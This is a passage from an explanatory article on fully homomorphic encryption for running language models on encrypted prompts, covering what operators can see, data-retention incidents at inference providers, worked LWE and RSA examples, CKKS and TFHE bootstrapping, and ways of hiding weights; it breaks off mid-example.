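# Fully homomorphic encryption for AI models: hiding data and computation from the operator, and the speed barrier

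## What the operator of a model can see, and the idea of computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer carry out any calculation on data without decrypting them. A client could encrypt a question, send it to a language model in a data centre, and receive an encrypted answer. Only the client, who holds the secret key, could read either. The operator, the company whose computers run the model, would handle only ciphertext (the scrambled form of the data) and never plaintext (the readable form). Cryptographers have known since 2009 that this is possible in principle. The obstacle is speed, because arithmetic on ciphertexts takes far more computation than the same arithmetic on plain numbers, and a language model does a great deal of arithmetic.

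### Where a request is readable

Suppose someone asks a cloud-hosted model to summarise a medical letter. Their device encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, so a person tapping the line can't read it. That protection ends where the operator's network begins. For requests to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe, OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare remove the encryption, so the first machine to hold the readable letter may belong to a subcontractor. The letter then travels to the servers that run the model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a large model in a data centre needs unencrypted access to the request, which rules out the end-to-end encryption that messaging apps use.

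Copies of user data accumulate as requests are processed. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. It may also store encrypted intermediate results of the model's arithmetic on the local machines for up to 24 hours, but a machine has to decrypt them before it can use them. Apple describes less deliberate copying. A load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming traffic over many servers, might log thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot it. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage might copy user data unintentionally, and criminals try to steal administrators' passwords because they give the same access.

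Security engineers distinguish between data in transit, at rest (in storage) and in use. Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and at rest, but not data in use. The medical letter is in use for as long as the model works on it.

### Promises not to keep data

Many operators offer business customers a setting called Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which they do not store prompts or responses after processing a request, but the setting does not restrict their access to the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated safety systems that examine each interaction, even for ZDR customers. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, regardless of the customer's settings. Operators have a legitimate reason to want to see more, because some kinds of misuse only show up across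 many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required 30 days of retention from businesses that wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

Even when an operator sincerely promises not to log certain data, outside researchers generally have no way to verify that the promise is kept, as Apple points out. The operator may be unable to guarantee it either, because any software update can add a log that nobody notices.

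*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that the security company Dragos tested such promises between July and November 2026 by planting canary tokens in about two million prompts. The tokens were unique web links and fake login keys. Each appeared in only one place, so anyone who tried a key must have read the prompt that contained it. At least three inference providers, companies that run models on behalf of others, had intruders in their systems, and none knew until Dragos told them.

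The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that at one provider, the intruder took every planted request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the copying happened where traffic first arrives. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR (zero data retention) flag. HD Moore, who leads research at Dragos, said a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

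Other people collected data without breaking in. On a marketplace that sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and kept what came through. One of them, a person in France with a Mac and a home internet connection, found passwords in two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them.

Dragos also found that one Chinese AI laboratory, which it did not name, had fetched the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as ZDR or "no data collection". This is weaker evidence than a stolen key, because a scanner can open a link without anyone reading or keeping the prompt. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax gave a similar explanation for its own systems, saying that its security monitoring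 had extracted web addresses from some requests, logged them and opened some of them. The explanation is plausible, but it still means that parts of ZDR requests were logged. Another case is harder to explain innocently. Somebody posted the link from one prompt in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so that person must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

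OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many such providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had responded to the findings by removing three providers and withdrawing ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. Hardware enclaves, which isolate data inside a processor while it works, reduce the exposure but have also had failures. NEAR AI acknowledged in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on 8 November an intruder on one of its servers could have observed requests running in its confidential mode.

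The threat model for encrypted computation assumes that anyone on the operator's side may read the client's data, including staff, subcontractors, resellers, intruders and anyone with a court order. It also assumes that the client's device, which holds the secret key, can be trusted. The operator is usually assumed to run the agreed program correctly but read everything it can. Encryption alone does not prevent an operator from running a different program, such as a smaller and cheaper model than the one the client paid for. It also does not hide who sent a request, when they sent it, how large it was or how long the servers worked on it.

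### Four operations and one equation

An ordinary encryption scheme has three operations: make keys, encrypt, decrypt. A homomorphic scheme has four.

- Key generation (KeyGen): the client makes a secret key, and usually also a public key for encrypting and some evaluation keys for the server.
- Encryption (Enc): the client turns a plaintext x into a ciphertext Enc(x).
- Evaluation (Eval): the server takes a function f and the ciphertext, and computes a new ciphertext without using the secret key.
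- Decryption (Dec): the client applies the secret key to a ciphertext and gets a plaintext back.

The scheme is correct for a function f if, for every input x,

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

In words, decrypting what the server sends back gives the same result as running f on the readable input. When x is a prompt and f is a language model, f(x) is the model's answer. Some schemes, including the one used in most work on encrypted language models, introduce a small numerical error, so the equation holds only approximately.

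A scheme can satisfy the equation and still be useless. Eval could return the original ciphertext together with a description of f, and Dec could recover x and then run f itself. The client would then run the whole computation and, in the case of a language model, would receive a copy of the model. Cryptographers therefore also require compactness, which means that the size of the returned ciphertext and the effort of decrypting it must not grow with the size of f. Security is a separate requirement, under which someone without the secret key should be unable to tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of any other.

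### A worked example with small numbers

The public-key system RSA, in its textbook form, has a limited version of this property, which a small example can show. Let n = 33 = 3 × 11, with public exponent e = 3 and secret exponent d = 7. The exponents undo each other because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Encrypting a number means raising it to the power 3 and keeping the remainder on division by 33. Decrypting works the same way, but with the power 7.

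The client wants a server to multiply 2 by 4 without seeing either number.

- Enc(2) = 2³ = 8.
- Enc(4) = 4³ = 64, which leaves remainder 31.
- The server multiplies the ciphertexts: 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves remainder 17.
- The client decrypts 17. Modulo 33, 17² is 25 and 17⁴ is 31, so 17⁷ = 17⁴ × 17² × 17 comes to 8.

That is 2 × 4. This works because 2³ × 4³ = (2 × 4)³, so the product of two encryptions is an encryption of the product. The same method fails for addition. The server can add 8 and 31 to get 39, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33, but 6 decrypts to 30 and the client wanted 2 + 4 = 6. RSA is therefore only partly homomorphic, because it supports only multiplication.

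It is also insecure in this form. Anyone can factor 33 and work out d, although using large primes prevents this. Textbook RSA also contains no randomness, so 2 always encrypts to 8. An operator who suspects that the hidden number is 2 can encrypt 2 with the public key and compare. If the input can only be yes or no, the operator needs at most two attempts to find it. Real RSA encryption mixes random padding into the message first, but the padding destroys the multiplicative property. An FHE scheme needs ciphertexts that are random enough to hide the message but structured enough to decrypt correctly after arithmetic. Each ciphertext therefore includes a small random error, called noise, which grows as the server computes.

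In the toy case, anyone who holds an encryption of a number m can multiply it by 8 to get an encryption of 2m without knowing m. This makes the scheme useful, but it also means that a ciphertext which decrypts cleanly is no evidence that the server did the calculation the client asked for.

### From one operation to any computation

A server that can add and multiply encrypted data can run any program with a fixed bound on its running time. Jeremy Kun, who works on FHE compilers at Google, explains this through circuits. If the data is encrypted bit by bit, addition (discarding the carry) is the logical operation XOR, and multiplication is AND. Any such program can be turned into a circuit of XOR and AND gates, which the server can run on the ciphertexts gate by gate. RSA only lets the server multiply, which gives it AND, and XOR can't be built from AND gates alone.

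A partly homomorphic scheme supports either addition or multiplication, which is enough for some tasks. Counting votes takes only addition, and Communications of the ACM's *Homomorphic Technologies Could Process Still-Encrypted Data* gives Microsoft's ElectionGuard voting software as an example of partly homomorphic encryption in use. A levelled scheme supports both operations, but the client limits the number of successive multiplications when choosing the scheme's parameters, and noise ruins the result if the calculation exceeds that limit. Such a scheme suits short calculations whose length is known beforehand. A fully homomorphic scheme has no such limit, because the server can reduce the noise in a ciphertext and continue computing. This step, called bootstrapping, takes a lot of computation.

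In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (1978), Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two of RSA's three inventors, and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a computer could process encrypted data without decrypting it. Their example was a small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing computer, an early equivalent of a cloud service. The company wants to know the average size of its loans without letting the computer's owners read the records. Ordinary encryption would protect the records but prevent the computer from calculating the average. They noticed that RSA offers a partial solution because it allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied. Over the next three decades, cryptographers found schemes that could add, or multiply, or do both for a few steps, but no secure scheme that could do both indefinitely.

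Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford and a researcher at IBM, produced the first FHE scheme in 2009. He started from a scheme that could do a limited number of additions and multiplications, and modified it so that it had just enough capacity to run its own decryption procedure on encrypted data. This procedure served as the refreshing step. Communications of the ACM describes his paper as a proof of concept, which is fair because it showed that FHE was possible but left open whether it could be practical.

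### What the server has to compute

For a language model, the function f is the model, and nearly all current language models are transformers. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes the relevant parts of a transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that share the same structure.

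Each layer does two main things. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies the token vectors by learned matrices to produce three new matrices, Q, K and V (for queries, keys and values), and computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of each key vector, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. Each token's new vector is therefore an average over the tokens it can draw on, in which the tokens most relevant to it count more. The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Normalisation steps also rescale the vectors. Training sets the entries of the learned matrices, which are the model's weights. A model with eight billion parameters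 has about eight billion weights.

Most of this computation is addition and multiplication, which suits FHE. Softmax and normalisation are harder because they involve exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the server has to approximate using additions and multiplications. The operator usually knows the weights, so applying them means multiplying a ciphertext by plain numbers. But attention multiplies Q by K, and both come from the client's prompt, so the server must multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which takes more computation.

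After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The server caches the K and V matrices of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but it must still generate tokens one at a time, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes through all the layers.

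Encryption complicates this loop because the operator must not learn which token was chosen. Either the client decrypts every result, picks the token and sends it back encrypted for the next pass, or the server must also pick the token and look up its vector on ciphertexts. Lim and colleagues note that existing systems assume the client splits the text into tokens and looks up their vectors before encrypting. In 2026, they still considered generating text entirely under encryption an open challenge. Bel-0, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text under encryption, was released on 30 November 2026.

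## How a server adds, multiplies and refreshes ciphertexts

Modern FHE schemes hide a message in a linear equation with a small error, called noise. A server can add and multiply these equations without knowing the secret, and much of the schemes' design goes into keeping the noise small as it does so.

### Encrypting with a noisy equation

The client chooses a modulus q, a scaling factor Δ and a secret list of whole numbers s. As in the RSA example, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by the modulus. To encrypt a message m, the client draws a fresh random list a, as long as s, and a small random error e, and computes

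b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q)

Here a·s is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To decrypt, the client computes b − a·s, which leaves Δm + e, then divides by Δ and rounds to the nearest whole number.

Take q = 64, s = (3, 5) and Δ = 16. A message can take four values, 0 to 3, because 4 × 16 = 64.

- Message 1, with a = (10, 7) and error 1: the inner product is 30 + 35 = 65, which leaves remainder 1, so b = 1 + 16 + 1 = 18.
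- Message 2, with a = (4, 9) and error 2: the inner product is 12 + 45 = 57, and 57 + 32 + 2 = 91, so b = 27.

The server adds the two ciphertexts entry by entry and gets a = (14, 16) and b = 45. The client then computes 14 × 3 + 16 × 5 = 122, which is 58 modulo 64. Subtracting this from 45 gives −13, which is 51 modulo 64. Since 51/16 is about 3.2, the client rounds to 3, the sum of 1 and 2.

The number 51 is 3 × 16 with an error of 3, so the two errors have added up as well. Rounding removes any error smaller than 8, half the scaling factor. Once the error reaches 8, the client has 56 instead of 51, and 56/16 = 3.5 rounds up to 4, which counts as 0 in this scheme, so the client gets a wrong answer without any warning.

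Multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number is just as simple. If the server triples every entry in the encryption of 1, it gets a = (30, 21) and b = 54, which decrypts to 3. The error also triples. An operator multiplies this way whenever it applies one of its model's weights to encrypted data.

The errors make the scheme secure. Without them, an attacker who had a few encryptions of known messages could find s by the elimination method taught in school. Elimination multiplies equations by constants and adds them together, which makes any errors grow until the answer can't be recovered. The scheme's security rests on the assumption, called learning with errors (LWE), that no efficient program can tell the noisy values a·s + e from random numbers (Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan, 2024, *SoK*). If this holds, adding such a value to Δm hides m from anyone who lacks s. The toy version offers no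 real protection because an attacker could try all 4,096 possible secrets. Real secrets contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

When a server adds ciphertexts with independent errors, the noise grows slowly. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the typical size of the total error grows with the square root of the number of ciphertexts. Adding 100 ciphertexts makes the error about ten times as large, so a server can do a great many additions before the noise becomes too large. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) is too optimistic when it suggests that repeated addition need not increase the noise because random errors average out to zero.

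### Multiplying two ciphertexts

We can explain multiplication by treating the two secret numbers as unknowns, x and y. A ciphertext stands for the formula b − a₁x − a₂y, where a₁ and a₂ are the entries of a. Substituting the correct secret numbers for x and y gives Δm + e. The server can multiply two such formulas without knowing x or y.

It needs a larger modulus to do so. Each message carries a factor of 16, so the product carries a factor of 256, and a multiple of 256 leaves no trace modulo 64. Suppose instead that the client encrypted the same messages modulo 1,024, with the same random lists and errors. The values of b are then 82 and 91, and the product is

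(82 − 10x − 7y)(91 − 4x − 9y) = 7462 − 1238x − 1375y + 40x² + 118xy + 63y²

Substituting x = 3 and y = 5 gives 17 × 34 = 578, which is 2 × 256 plus an error of 66. The server then divides the ciphertext's numbers by 16 and rounds them, which also reduces the modulus from 1,024 to 64. The client would now find 36, apart from a little rounding error. Since 36 is 2 × 16 plus an error of 4, it decrypts to 2, the product of 1 and 2.

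In general,

(Δm₁ + e₁)(Δm₂ + e₂) = Δ²m₁m₂ + Δ(m₁e₂ + m₂e₁) + e₁e₂

and after division by Δ the error is m₁e₂ + m₂e₁, plus the small term e₁e₂/Δ. Each error has been multiplied by the other message. With messages as small as 1 and 2 the difference from addition is slight, an error of about 4 instead of 3, but messages in the hundreds would enlarge the errors hundreds of times.

Without the division, errors grow much faster. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes a simple scheme based on whole numbers in which multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies their errors, so the new error has about as many bits as the two original errors combined. Squaring a ciphertext ten times in a row would turn a 10-bit error into one of about 10,000 bits.

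Multiplication also makes the ciphertext longer. The original ciphertexts had three numbers each, and their product has six, because the formula now includes x², xy and y². With a secret of 800 numbers, a single multiplication would lengthen a ciphertext from 801 numbers to 321,201, and the next multiplication would lengthen it further.

Relinearisation turns the formula back into a linear one. Before the computation starts, the client publishes encryptions of x², xy and y² (9, 15 and 25 in the example) under the ordinary secret. An encryption of 9 is itself a linear formula in x and y whose value is close to 9, so the server can replace 40x² with 40 times that formula. It does the same for the other two terms and adds everything up, which leaves three numbers again.

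Multiplying by 40 would also multiply the error in the published encryption by 40, and in a real scheme the coefficient can be almost as large as the modulus. To limit the error, the client can publish encryptions of 9, 18, 36, 72 and so on. Since 40 = 32 + 8, the server adds the encryptions of 8 × 9 and 32 × 9, which brings in only two small errors. Alternatively, the client can make the published keys with a modulus larger by a factor P, and the server can divide by P afterwards, which shrinks most of the added error. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) derives bounds for both methods. Each leaves some extra error, which the designer can keep small by choosing suitable parameters.

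Relinearisation is one use of key switching, a more general operation that converts a ciphertext under one secret key into a ciphertext of the same message under another. The encryptions published for key switching make up much of the evaluation keys that a client sends to the server. These keys can be very large, but the client sends them once and the server reuses them.

### Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext

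An LWE ciphertext uses hundreds of numbers to encrypt one small message. Ring-LWE is more compact because it uses polynomials instead of lists. *TFHE-SBC* (2025) treats both as cases of one definition, in which LWE encrypts a single number and multiplies the random part by the secret with an inner product, while Ring-LWE encrypts a polynomial and uses a polynomial product.

A Ring-LWE ciphertext is a pair of polynomials with N coefficients each, where N is a power of two. To stop products from getting longer, the scheme sets Xᴺ equal to −1. If N = 4, for example, multiplying 1 + 2X³ by X gives X + 2X⁴, which becomes X − 2. One polynomial product gives N noisy equations, so 2N numbers can carry a message of N coefficients. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives three polynomials, however large N is, and the server needs only an encryption of s² to reduce them to two. The regular structure that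 saves this work may also help an attacker. The theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 exploits such structure and does not affect plain LWE, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers.

CKKS, an FHE scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, encodes the client's numbers as a polynomial's values at N/2 chosen points. If the client wrote the numbers directly into the coefficients, multiplication would mix them together. The client finds a polynomial that takes the desired values at the chosen points, multiplies it by the scaling factor and rounds the coefficients to whole numbers. Multiplying two polynomials multiplies their values at every point, so if one has the value 2 at a point and the other has the value 5, their product has the value 10 there.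 The chosen points are complex numbers whose Nth power is −1, so replacing Xᴺ with −1 leaves the values at those points unchanged.

Each point is called a slot. With N = 65,536, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, so multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies 32,768 pairs of numbers at once. Ordinary processors use a similar arrangement, which programmers call SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data".

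Slots do not interact on their own, but most calculations need to combine values from different slots. The server lines these values up with a rotation, which shifts every value by the same number of places and moves those that fall off one end to the other. For example, to sum the slots (1, 2, 3, 4), the server rotates them by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds this to the original, giving (4, 6, 4, 6). Rotating that result by one place and adding again gives 10 in every slot. Summing 32,768 slots this way takes 15 rotations.

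A rotation replaces X with a suitable power of X throughout the ciphertext. This alters the secret along with the message, so the server has to follow it with a key switch, which needs a separate key for each shift distance. The key switch makes rotations among the slower operations, although they do not use up any of the ciphertext's capacity for multiplication.

The server can use rotations to multiply an encrypted vector by a matrix. For a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) and the encrypted vector (5, 6), the server multiplies the vector by the main diagonal, (2, 4), and gets (10, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (1, 3), and gets (6, 15). The sum, (16, 39), is the correct product. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 diagonals, so the obvious method would need 4,095 rotations. The server can reduce this to about 126 by computing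 63 small rotations once, grouping the products and then rotating whole groups.

Attention requires multiplying two encrypted matrices. Lim and colleagues describe a packing that reads a matrix along its diagonals, which lets the server compute the product with rotations and slot-by-slot multiplications, none of which takes another multiplication's result as input. They also describe systems that fill the slots with several prompts to spread the work over more requests. These prompts must share one key, so they must come from a single client or from clients who trust each other with their data.

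### Levels and rescaling

The toy multiplication began modulo 1,024 and ended modulo 64. A second multiplication would lose the message, because 64 is too small to hold the extra factor of 16. The ciphertext started with one level, which allows one multiplication, and has now used it.

CKKS extends this to a longer chain. The starting modulus is a product q₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L, where each p is a prime close to the scaling factor. After every multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext by the last remaining prime and drops that prime from the modulus. This step, called rescaling, returns the scaling factor to its normal size and reduces the error by the same proportion. It also discards the least significant digits of the result. When only q₀ is left, the server can still add ciphertexts but can't multiply them.

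Each multiplication in a sequence uses one level, while multiplications done in parallel share a level. To compute x⁸, a server can multiply by x seven times, which uses seven levels, or square three times, which uses three. Programmers of encrypted models therefore care a lot about the length of the longest chain of multiplications.

The exponentials and the division in softmax use up many levels. For the exponential, Lim and colleagues give the approximation

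eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

with k equal to 7 or 8. The server only has to square a number k times. For x = 1 and k = 7 the result is 2.708, compared with the true value of 2.718, and it takes seven levels. Division can use Newton's method, which improves an estimate z of 1/a by replacing it with z(2 − az). Starting from 0.2 as an estimate of 1/4, one step gives 0.24 and the next gives 0.2496. Each step contains two multiplications in sequence, so it uses two levels. The whole softmax may easily take more than ten, and a large model computes a softmax in every one of its layers.

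Exponentials cause a further problem. A strongly negative input gives a result so close to zero that the noise obscures it, and a large positive input gives a huge number. Systems therefore subtract a constant, or an estimate of the largest input, from every input before taking the exponential, which leaves the softmax unchanged.

For a deep calculation, it is better to use a moderate number of levels and replenish them along the way than to start with a modulus large enough for the whole model. As Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan note, the difficulty of LWE depends on the ratio of the modulus to the errors, so a larger modulus with the same errors makes the secret easier to find. The client must then compensate with longer polynomials, which slow down every operation.

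### Refreshing a ciphertext

Decrypting a ciphertext removes its noise because the final rounding step eliminates the error. The client could decrypt the ciphertext, encrypt the result again and send it back, but the client would then have to stay involved throughout the computation. In Gentry's refreshing step, the server instead runs the decryption procedure under encryption, for which it needs only an encrypted copy of the secret key.

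Take the toy sum from earlier, a = (14, 16) and b = 45, with its error of 3.

1. In advance, the client gives the server encryptions of the secret numbers 3 and 5. These are fresh and use a larger modulus.
2. The server treats 14, 16 and 45 as ordinary known numbers, since it can read the ciphertext even though it can't decrypt it.
3. It computes 45 − 14 × Enc(3) − 16 × Enc(5). The result is an encryption of 45 − 42 − 80 = −77.
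4. Still under encryption, it removes the multiples of 64, which turns −77 into 51.
5. It divides by 16 and rounds, also under encryption, and obtains a new encryption of 3.

The server never sees 3, 5, −77 or 51. During the procedure the message has two layers of encryption, and the server removes only the inner one.

The rounding removed the old error of 3, just as it would have if the client had decrypted. The calculations in steps 3 to 5 add noise to the new ciphertext, but the amount depends on the decryption procedure, not on how noisy the old ciphertext was. An old error of 7 would have led to the same amount of new noise. For refreshing to succeed, Gentry says, the new noise must be smaller than the old noise that the procedure removed, with room left for at least one more operation. The server can then alternate between computing and refreshing indefinitely, provided it refreshes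 each ciphertext before the error reaches 8. After that, the rounding produces the wrong message, and the new ciphertext encrypts that wrong message.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller who gives her workers gold in locked boxes with built-in gloves. The gloves stiffen after a minute, before a worker can finish a ring, so she also supplies a second box with the key to the first locked inside it. The worker puts the first box into the second, unlocks it using the second box's gloves, and continues working. This works only if unlocking the first box takes less than a minute.

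His simple whole-number scheme initially failed this test. Its decryption involved multiplying two very long numbers, one of them derived from the secret key, and this alone generated more noise than the scheme could tolerate. Gentry and his co-authors published a hint about the key, a long list of numbers in which a small secret selection adds up to the number derived from the key. The server does most of the multiplication openly with this list, so the decryption procedure only has to add up the selected results, which made it short enough to pass the test. The scheme's security then also depends on attackers being unable to find the selection.

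CKKS has no step 5, because it treats the error as part of an approximate number and so cannot round it off. Its bootstrapping restores levels but keeps the existing error and adds a little more. The server first reinterprets the ciphertext modulo a much larger number, which brings back unwanted multiples of the old modulus, giving −77 instead of 51, for example. Removing these multiples in step 4 is the hard part, because the server can only add and multiply. Conventional methods approximate the removal with a high-degree polynomial, which uses up a good part of the levels that the larger modulus provides.

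*TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) builds on a newer method that places numbers around a circle. On a clock face with 64 marks, −77 and 51 fall on the same mark, so this placement removes the unwanted multiples without any polynomial. Adding two numbers corresponds to multiplying their positions on the circle, written as complex numbers. The decryption formula is a sum with one term for each nonzero bit of the secret, so it becomes a product with the same number of factors. The server can multiply the factors in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes five levels for 32 factors. It then extracts the height of the resulting point on the circle, which is the sine of the angle and is nearly proportional to the message when the message is small.

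The method works best when the secret is sparse, meaning it has few nonzero bits, but a sparse secret is easier to guess. The server therefore switches the ciphertext to a sparse secret only for bootstrapping. Köstler and Guimarães spend much of their paper working out how sparse that secret can safely be. Depending on the parameters, their procedure leaves one to nine levels for the actual computation.

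### A key encrypted under itself

Bootstrapping requires the client to publish an encryption of its secret key. If the client encrypts that key under a second, independent key, the scheme's ordinary security is enough to protect it, because the server receives just one more ciphertext that it can't read. The client then has to encrypt the second key under a third, and so on. Gentry showed that such a chain is safe, but the client has to choose its length in advance, and the number of keys grows with the depth of the computation.

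In practice, clients encrypt the key under itself and use the result as often as they like. Standard definitions of security cover only messages that do not depend on the key, so this practice requires an extra assumption, called circular security, that encrypting the key under itself is safe. Relinearisation also requires a form of this assumption, because the client publishes s² encrypted under s.

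Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan illustrate the danger with a contrived scheme that is secure unless someone encrypts the secret key, in which case it outputs the key in readable form. Nobody has found a comparable weakness in the schemes used for FHE, and Gentry remarks that such a weakness would be strange. Still, Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan call it embarrassing that after more than a decade researchers had no proof that these schemes can safely encrypt their own keys. They add that other circular versions of LWE, proposed for hiding the workings of programs and said to resemble those used in FHE, were broken soon after publication. They propose a single, precise conjecture that would cover several FHE schemes and give attackers a clear target. It does not extend directly to Ring-LWE, the version of LWE that CKKS uses.

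The circular security assumption was still standard in 2026, when *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE* (Yang, Yu and Susilo, 2026) relied on it for a scheme that withstands stronger attackers. In theory, FHE can avoid the assumption. An abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) describes a scheme that does so by using functional encryption, in which a key reveals only a chosen function of the hidden data. Encrypted language models do not use schemes of this kind.

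### Tables or long vectors

TFHE, the other scheme common in work on encrypted AI, usually encrypts one whole number of a few bits at a time and gives exact results. Its bootstrapping can also apply a function to the message while refreshing the ciphertext.

The toy example shows how. Suppose the server wants an encryption of f(3), for some function f, from the noisy value 51. It prepares a table with 64 entries, in which positions 40 to 55 all contain f(3), positions 24 to 39 contain f(2), and so on. If it could turn the table until entry 51 came to the front, it would find f(3) there. Entry 50 or 53 would have given the same answer, so the table takes care of the rounding. The server does not know that the number is 51, but it knows the parts of the ciphertext from which 51 follows. It writes the table into the coefficients of a polynomial, where multiplying by a power of X turns it. For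 each bit of the secret, it computes the table both with and without the corresponding turn, and uses the encrypted bit to select one of the two. After several hundred such steps the right entry is at the front. (Because Xᴺ equals −1, entries change sign when they pass the end, and implementations often leave one bit of the message unused to avoid trouble.)

*Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) uses the common name for this, programmable bootstrapping. Programmable bootstrapping makes comparisons and thresholds easy, because the server only needs to write the right table. A table of squares is enough for multiplication, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. But each additional bit in the message doubles the number of values the table must distinguish, so the numbers must stay small. Larger numbers have to be split into pieces, which makes arithmetic on them laborious.

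In CKKS, by contrast, arithmetic on long vectors is easy, but a comparison has to be approximated by a polynomial. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) points out that such a polynomial can't be accurate close to zero, where the true answer jumps from one value to another. Two other schemes, BGV and BFV, pack long vectors as CKKS does but calculate exactly with whole numbers, and their bootstrapping methods are slow.

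For a long time, TFHE also refreshed single values faster than CKKS. In November 2026, Köstler and Guimarães's CKKS method refreshed one number in 4.6 milliseconds on 32 processor threads, compared with 7.3 milliseconds for a leading TFHE library on the same machine. The two operations are not quite equivalent, because TFHE applied a table to an exact 4-bit value, while the CKKS method returned an approximate number with about 6.5 bits of precision.

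CKKS is the better match for a neural network. A language model mostly multiplies large matrices by vectors, which fill the slots well, while a TFHE server would have to process the same numbers one by one. The model also follows the same sequence of operations for every prompt, so the server never has to choose a path based on data it can't read. Neural networks also tolerate small errors. Lim and colleagues report that replacing softmax and similar functions with polynomials reduced accuracy only minimally across several encrypted systems. This is encouraging, but those systems ran smaller models than today's chatbots, and small errors might accumulate over a long answer.

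A server can also convert ciphertexts between schemes, using CKKS for the matrices and TFHE for comparisons. The conversion slows quickly as numbers get longer. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* cites measurements in which it took 44 seconds to evaluate 6-bit inputs and 163 seconds to evaluate 8-bit ones. Bel-0 uses CKKS throughout. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that it runs all 32 layers of the model Llama 3.1 8B with the original weights and chooses the next token on encrypted data.

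## Hiding the data, the weights or the computation itself

Bel-0's operator cannot read the client's prompt, but it can read the model's weights. This hardly matters for Llama 3.1 8B, because anyone can download its weights. A company with a secret model may also want to hide the weights from the owner of the machines that run it or from its own customers, and encrypting the prompt doesn't hide them from either.

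### What to encrypt, and who holds the key

People use the phrase "encrypted AI" for three different arrangements.

| What is secret | Who holds the key | What the operator learns | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's data | The client | The weights, but not the prompt or answer | The answer |
| The data and the weights | The client if it owns the model, otherwise the client and the model's owner jointly | The model's architecture | The answer |
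| The data and the whole program | As above | A limit on the program's size | The answer |

In the first arrangement, the client makes the keys and the operator multiplies the client's ciphertexts by weights it can read. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the standard setup for private language models. It suits a developer that runs its own servers and so doesn't need to hide the weights from the operator. The Bel-0 preview follows this arrangement except for the key. Belfort, which built Bel-0, says in *Current limitations* that all users share one secret key and that the documentation gives the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, so the preview is only suitable for test data. Testers have also run Bel-0 with their own keys.

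The second arrangement would suit a bank that has trained its own model and rents machines to run it. The bank encrypts the model and the data under one key, and nobody else needs to decrypt anything. If the model belongs to another company, it is harder to decide who should hold the key. In *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025), the weights are readable or encrypted depending on whether the model's owner is willing to share them with the server. Even if the weights are encrypted, the operator learns the number of layers and the size of each matrix, because it has to carry out the operations.

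The third arrangement hides the operations too. The server runs a universal circuit, a fixed circuit that takes an encrypted description of the program as an extra input. A single logic gate shows the principle. Let x and y be encrypted bits, and let four more encrypted bits, t₀₀ to t₁₁, list the gate's output for each combination of inputs. The server computes

t₀₀(1 − x)(1 − y) + t₀₁(1 − x)y + t₁₀x(1 − y) + t₁₁xy

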